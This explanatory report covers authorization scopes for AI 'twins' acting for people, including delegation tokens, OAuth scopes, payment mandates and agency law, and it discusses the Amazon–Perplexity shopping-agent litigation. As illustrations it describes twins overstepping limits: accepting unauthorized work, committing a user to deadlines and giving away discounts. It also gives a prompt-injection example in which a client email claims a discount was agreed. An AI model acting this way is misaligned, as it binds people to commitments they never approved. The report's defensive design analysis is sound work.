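An *authorization scope* is a written statement of what an agent may do, with whom, up to what limit and for how long, preferably in a form that software can check. Its purpose is to prevent a twin from making a bad promise, whereas lawsuits and insurance can only divide the loss afterward.

The consultant's twin already had a very short authorization scope, since its settings allowed it only to answer questions and book meetings. But the client couldn't see those settings, and they didn't stop the twin from saying yes to the client. Engineers have good methods for showing a scope to a counterparty, but getting a talking program to stay within one is much harder.

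### Credentials that a counterparty can check

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for people to give an AI agent permission that strangers can verify. The agent would carry three digital credentials, or *tokens*:

- The *user's ID token* identifies the person. An identity provider issues it, just as it does when someone logs in to a website with an existing account.
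- The *agent-ID token* identifies the software, and can describe what it is and isn't able to do.
- The *delegation token* contains the permission itself. The user signs it with a secret key. It includes a reference to each of the other tokens, such as a digital fingerprint, so nobody can attach it to a different agent. It should also have an expiry date or an address where anyone can check whether the user has revoked it.

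To set this up, the consultant logs in with the identity provider, registers the twin there and signs a delegation token for booking meetings. The twin presents its tokens to a client's scheduling system, which checks the signatures to verify that the twin is an AI agent, that it represents this consultant, and that the consultant has allowed it to book meetings.

A fraudster with a perfect clone of the consultant's face couldn't produce a valid delegation token without the secret key. The consultant should keep that key where the twin can't use it, because otherwise the twin could sign its own permissions.

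Tokens would also make a strict mandate rule more practical, because a client's software could check one in less than a second.

South and colleagues want agents to disclose their limitations as well. In one of their examples, a physician's AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal gives it everything a physician would get. The agent can only process text, so its diagnosis leaves out a specialist's video assessment. The agent adds a standard caveat to the diagnosis, but the physician overlooks it. If the agent's credentials had listed the limitation, the portal could have requested human review.

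Legally, a delegation token resembles the art collector's letter to the auction house. It comes from the principal and the counterparty sees it, so a client could use it to show apparent authority. If a consultant's token permits jobs up to $10,000, a private instruction to the replica to accept none won't protect the consultant against a client who has checked the token.

### What an OAuth scope leaves out

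The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0, a widely used protocol for letting one online service use another on someone's behalf. Suppose a traveler wants a calendar app to show flights booked with an airline. The traveler approves this once, and the app receives a token instead of the traveler's airline password. The app presents this token whenever it needs the itinerary, even while the traveler is offline.

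Each token lists one or more *scopes*, which are usually short labels. An app with the scope `files.read` may read the user's files. The label doesn't include the purpose of the reading, the task or the recipient of the contents. A consultant's twin that has this scope to answer questions about published reports can also open a confidential draft and read it aloud to the client's competitor.

When a replica shares a document it was only meant to read, the mistake is in the permission as well as the replica's behavior, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. Permission to read a document needn't include permission to transmit it, so a system has to decide separately at each boundary the information crosses.

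Tokens are also inflexible. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents are fixed once it is issued, while an agent may come up with actions that nobody thought to list. They think it is more practical to limit what an agent can act on, for example by letting it "edit proposals but not budgets".

South and colleagues also prefer to start with limits on resources, because ordinary software can enforce a rule about a folder or an account. In their proposal, a user writes a rule in plain English, such as one allowing access to a project's folders except the financial ones, and a language model turns it into formal rules for the user to check. South and colleagues don't rely on the plain English alone, because a phrase like "private emails" can mean different things in different contexts.

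Engineers have extended OAuth to carry more detail. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, approved one called Rich Authorization Requests in 2023. It replaces the short label with a structured description. A request to book a meeting could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "client_meeting",
  "actions": ["book"],
  "client": "Harbor Foods",
  "purpose": "discuss published report",
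  "max_minutes": 60
}
```

The standard requires only the `type` field, and whoever runs the receiving service defines most of the rest. This is a limitation for consultants, because a client's system has to recognize `client_meeting` before it can enforce the sixty-minute limit.

Another OAuth standard, token exchange, lets a program swap one token for another, such as a narrower one for a single task. The new token can allow either *impersonation*, where the receiving system can't tell the program from the user, or *delegation*, where the token identifies both and shows that the program is the one acting. A twin should always use delegation when it contacts other software, however closely it imitates its owner on screen.

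Payment companies need more proof than this, because they have to decide who pays when a customer disputes a charge. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses signed statements called *mandates*. With an *intent mandate*, a user sets conditions in advance, such as buying two concert tickets for at most $200 in total. With a *cart mandate*, the user approves the exact items and price.

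If the client in the consultant's dispute had used a buying agent, a mandate could have proved that she was willing to pay $8,000 for a report, but not that the consultant was willing to write one.

### Suggesting, acting and committing

Before filling in the details of a scope, the consultant has to decide roughly how much authority to give the replica. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. A low-authority twin only suggests actions. A medium-authority twin carries out bounded tasks, such as booking appointments or sending reminders. A high-authority twin can use accounts, commit the person it represents to decisions, spend money or disclose information.

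Bonagiri and colleagues argue that an AI twin that drafts someone's emails shouldn't start accepting contracts without separate authorization. They imagine a designer called Maya, whose twin drafts her replies and eventually attends minor meetings for her. Her coworkers come to treat it as Maya. It commits her to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have stated directly.

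They treat autonomy, meaning how far a twin acts without being asked, as separate from authority. The consultant's case supports this. The twin only answered an offer and didn't seek work or start a negotiation, so a setting that stopped it from taking the initiative would have made no difference.

The three levels would work well as a settings menu, but they are too coarse to resolve a contract dispute. For example, booking a meeting is a bounded task, but it also commits the consultant to attend.

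Engineers' scales of automation would allow finer distinctions. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known one in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Three of the scale's ten levels are particularly relevant here. At level 5, the computer acts only if a person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person objects in time. At level 7, it acts and then informs the person.

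The consultant should choose a level for each kind of act instead of one for the whole twin. Level 7 is fine for booking a meeting, which the consultant can cancel with an apology. New work belongs at level 5 rather than level 6, because at level 6 a missed notification would commit the consultant to a contract. A consultant who spent the afternoon on a plane could be committed to writing two reports by the time they landed.

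### A scope for the consultant's twin

Suppose the consultant rewrites the twin's permissions after the $8,000 call and also wants the twin to sell copies of finished reports, which need no further work. The new scope could read as follows.

| Field | Setting |
|---|---|
| Permitted acts | Answer questions. Book meetings of up to an hour. Sell copies of finished reports at list price, and give discounts or refunds on them. Never accept new work or quote a price for it. |
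| Topics | Published reports, services and availability. Nothing about drafts, other clients or the consultant's finances. |
| Counterparties | Existing clients, and new customers with a confirmed email address. No website or company that refuses AI agents. |
| Money limit | $500 in discounts or refunds per sale, and $4,000 a month in total. |
| Duration | 90 days, unless the consultant renews it. |
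| Disclosure | Every conversation begins: "I'm an AI. I can't accept new work or agree to a price for it, but I'll pass on your offer." |
| Confirmation | New work requires an order that the consultant has personally signed, showing the client, the task, the price and the deadline. |
| Sub-delegation | None, except that a calendar service may receive the time of a meeting and the names of the people attending. |
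| Revocation | One switch stops the twin, cancels its tokens and emails everyone it has dealt with under this scope. |
| Log | A transcript of every conversation, and an alert the same day about anything that sounds like a promise of new work. |

The scope lists permitted acts as express instructions, which in agency law override any permission that the replica's earlier behavior might imply. It also lists prohibitions, because a list of permitted uses, even one specific enough for a performers' union, leaves unsettled much of what a talking replica may say.

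A twin does not owe the duty of loyalty that a human assistant does, so the consultant has to write the prohibitions down. The list of topics replaces part of that duty.

Limiting the twin to known counterparties helps because apparent authority depends on what a principal has conveyed to a particular person. The consultant can send existing clients the scope and keep a record of who received it. It would be much harder to show later what an anonymous visitor knew.

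The money limit is harder to publish. A customer who doesn't know about it is in much the same position as the auction house that didn't know about the art collector's limit. But if the consultant announces it, customers will ask for $500 off. The consultant could reasonably keep this limit private and accept that a customer who gets a larger discount may be entitled to keep it. The ban on new work should be public, because disclosing it has no downside and a mistake there could commit the consultant to weeks of labor. South and colleagues describe credentials that can reveal some fields and withhold others, so a replica's credential could show the ban and hide the discount limit.

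The expiry date follows the rule that an agent's actual authority ends when an agreed period does. Ninety days is short, but it helps because a program won't detect its owner's death. If the consultant dies, nobody renews the scope, and the twin stops responding within three months.

The greeting puts the client on notice of the limit, which helps the consultant under agency law and under Article 8 of the United Nations model law in countries that have enacted it.

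The confirmation rule should appear in the terms that clients accept, not just in the twin's settings. An ordinary contract term under which no job exists without a signed order would protect the consultant better than the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act's rule on agreed security procedures, which covers only errors in transmission. The order has to show the price and the deadline, because approval after the fact counts only if the person approving knew the material facts.

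Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, an agent may sub-delegate its authority only with the principal's express permission. Ibrahim and Li add a technical rule, *attenuation*, under which each delegation in a chain must be narrower than the last. A calendar service the replica uses can therefore schedule meetings but can't sell reports.

Canceling the tokens ends the twin's actual authority within seconds. Its apparent authority can last longer, as the fired building manager's did, so the switch also sends emails.

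The alerts matter because the client's position gets stronger each day she relies on a promise the consultant hasn't noticed. A complete log without alerts might even make the consultant look worse, because OpenAI's terms, for example, require users to review what their agents send.

### How much a cap can save

The money limit puts a figure on the consultant's risk. Suppose that the twin makes 200 sales a month and that 2 percent involve a mistaken discount or refund. That is four mistakes a month. If none can cost more than $500, the expected loss is at most

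$$200 \times 0.02 \times \$500 = \$2{,}000 \text{ a month.}$$

Halving either the limit or the rate of mistakes would reduce this figure to $1,000. The consultant can change the limit in a minute but can do little to improve the model. The 2 percent is an assumption, because nobody has measured how often twins make commitments that their owners would have refused.

The scope also has a monthly limit because some months will be worse than average. If the mistakes are independent, about one month in twenty will have eight or more, and eight could cost $4,000. But they may well not be independent. If a customer finds a sentence that reliably produces a $500 refund and posts it online, all 200 sales could go wrong, for a total of $100,000.

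A cap on a replica that sells should limit the value it can give away. Shopping agents usually have a spending limit, but the consultant's twin erred by charging too little. A rule against deals worth more than $10,000 would have allowed the $8,000 job. A cap on discounts would have blocked it, because the twin had discounted the job by $4,000, eight times the $500 limit.

A $500 limit on refunds also does not cap the damages for a broken promise. If a twin assures a customer that a report's figures are current when they are two years old, the resulting loss could be far larger than the price of the report.

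### Promises that pass no permission check

A scope only works if something enforces it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources. They argue that software should compare each action with the user's permission at the moment an agent calls a tool, meaning an outside program that does something for it, such as issuing a refund. Relying on a broad credential issued to the agent at startup would mean trusting the agent with everything it does afterwards.

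This works well for the money limit. If the twin submits a $600 refund request and the limit is $500, the payment system pays nothing until the consultant approves, no matter how persuasive the customer was.

But the twin accepted the $8,000 job by speaking. It made no payment and opened no file, so a check on payments and files would not have stopped it.

One remedy is to treat what the replica says as an action. A second model could read each sentence before the client receives it and block any that sounds like an acceptance of work. It might catch "I accept" but miss "Great, I'll get started on Monday." It would also have to tell a price quote from an offer, a distinction on which courts have disagreed for more than a century. This check is easier by email than on a video call, where a long pause before every answer would be odd.

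A better remedy is to ensure that conversation alone can't legally bind the consultant. If the client's terms require a signed order for new work, the twin's "yes" is at most a step toward a deal. Signing the order is a tool call, so software can check permissions at that point and reserve the tool for the consultant.

A client who has never seen the terms isn't bound by their requirement for an order. The consultant can also weaken that requirement by repeatedly doing jobs without an order, since a client may then reasonably conclude that orders are optional.

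### Approvals that nobody reads

If all 200 sales needed approval, the consultant would get about ten requests a day, nearly all of them routine. South and colleagues call the likely result "prompt fatigue", in which people grant permission without a proper review. They suggest fixed rules for common cases and asking the user only about rare or sensitive ones. Anything the rules neither allow nor forbid would go to the user.

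That division seems right, so the sample scope requires a signature only for new work. But requests still have to be classified, and if the system wrongly treats one as routine, the consultant will never get the chance to refuse it.

Even after the consultant has read and approved a request, the twin can do something different. For example, the consultant might approve a job at $12,000, and the twin might then send the client an order for $8,000. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called SUDP that guards against this. The user approves one precisely described operation, and a separate program that holds the passwords will carry out only an operation that matches the description.

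### When every check passes

Even a perfect technical record may not settle whether an action was authorized. The law firm FBT Gibbons gives the example of an office that tells an AI agent to reorder the usual printer toner. The toner is out of stock, so the agent buys a substitute from a new seller and pays extra for overnight delivery. The purchase is below the spending limit and the office's settings allow substitutes, but the office manager still says that nobody authorized it.

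The seller has a genuine account, a valid payment and proof of delivery. FBT Gibbons points out that this evidence rebuts an accusation of fraud, but the office's complaint is that its agent exceeded its authority. Card dispute systems may have no good category for that complaint. The firm expects that when nobody can reconstruct how a broad instruction led to a particular purchase, the loss may fall on whoever was best placed to keep the record.

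The consultant's scope has similar gaps. A customer could buy eight reports, read them all, and ask for a $500 refund on each. Every refund would be within the limit and the total would be exactly $4,000, but the consultant would have refused any after the second.

A court would probably treat these refunds as authorized, because the consultant expressly allowed refunds up to $500 and could have added a condition. A limit of one refund per customer would close this gap, but the next customer will find another. Courts applying agency law fill such gaps by asking what the agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted. A sensible assistant would have become suspicious, but a payment system that checks only amounts can't make that judgment.

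A consultant's replica may issue a refund that is within its machine-readable limits but that the consultant didn't want. This is a reason to keep the permitted acts few and to treat those limits as outer boundaries.

### Problems that remain unsolved

Surapani and colleagues set three basic requirements for an agent's important actions: each action should be traceable to a person, shown to be within what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three. The main gaps are enforcement while the agent is running and *aggregation bounds*, which limit the combined effect of many individually permitted actions.

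The monthly total in the consultant's scope is a simple aggregation bound, but simultaneous conversations make it harder to enforce. Suppose that $500 of the month's allowance remains and the twin is talking to three customers at once. If it checks the balance in all three conversations before recording any refund, it can grant each customer $500 and give away $1,500 in total. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, Bounded Agents, that tracks an agent's history and budget to reject prohibited combinations of actions, but its guarantee assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time.

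An approval can also become outdated before the twin acts on it, for instance if the consultant withdraws permission while an email is waiting to go out. If a payment system fails to confirm that a refund went through and the twin tries again, the customer may get the money twice. Zhou and Zhang conclude that systems have to reassess permission as the work proceeds, not just at the first request.

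A client's email might contain the sentence "the consultant has already agreed to half price." A twin may need that email for facts about the project, but the email cannot authorize a discount. Surapani and colleagues treat such *prompt injection* as a way around authorization, in which outside text is treated as if it had the user's authority.

The protocols that agents use to connect to tools and to each other don't yet solve this. Zhou and Zhang report that two of the main ones, the Model Context Protocol and Agent-to-Agent, standardize how the parties identify themselves but provide only coarse scopes. Researchers have built finer controls, but each covers part of the problem and depends on its own assumptions.

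They also recommend that researchers test what unauthorized effects an agent could still cause, and not only review what it did. If the consultant's twin accepted no work for six months, that wouldn't show it was unable to, because perhaps no client made an offer it would have accepted.

### Amazon's permission and the shopper's

A scope records what the user allows, but it can't give an agent the right to enter someone else's system. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over the shopping agent Comet is about that right.

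Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its Comet browser was shopping for a real person and for refusing to stop when asked. Amazon won an injunction in March 2026, but the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit paused it before it took effect and vacated it on August 4.

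Amazon had a fairly good precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the same court. The court held that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users voluntarily gave that company their passwords (Jones Day, 2026). A company that keeps accessing the platform after receiving a cease-and-desist letter violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

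The appeals court distinguished Comet by how it works. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Comet is a browser on the shopper's computer. Its assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court therefore held that the shopper, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

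The court called Comet's assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", but that doesn't establish that shoppers must pay for whatever the assistant buys. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the judges limited their holding to "access" under the hacking statute. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds.

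The result might also be different for a twin that runs on its provider's servers and logs in to websites from there. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) says the court ruled on the facts presented. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman says the decision invites courts to look closely at how much a provider does for its users. The provider, rather than the user, would at some point count as the one acting, but nobody has yet defined that point.

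The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). But a footnote in the August opinion had preserved Amazon's ability to control access through its terms of service. Amazon soon relied on those terms, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). On September 20 it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, and told users that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions they had agreed to. The next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that also relied on contract law.

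Amazon argues that apps that buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as it says food delivery apps do with restaurants. It objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see people's passwords. Constantin adds that Amazon complains about agents bypassing its personalized shopping pages, which suggests that better security wouldn't resolve all of its objections.

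The credentials that South and colleagues propose would meet the objections about identification and passwords. With a delegation token, Muse could identify itself to Amazon as an AI agent acting for a particular customer, and the customer wouldn't have to hand over a password. Amazon could still refuse the agent after verifying the customer's permission.

Refusal also creates a risk for the user. If the shopper is the one who accesses the website, the shopper may be breaking its terms. Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims against users. He also worries that websites will claim more control than they need, exposing people to liability unless they research the terms of every service they visit.

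This is why the consultant's sample scope excludes websites and companies that refuse AI agents. If a client's supplier portal bans AI agents, the consultant will have to log in and type the invoice by hand.
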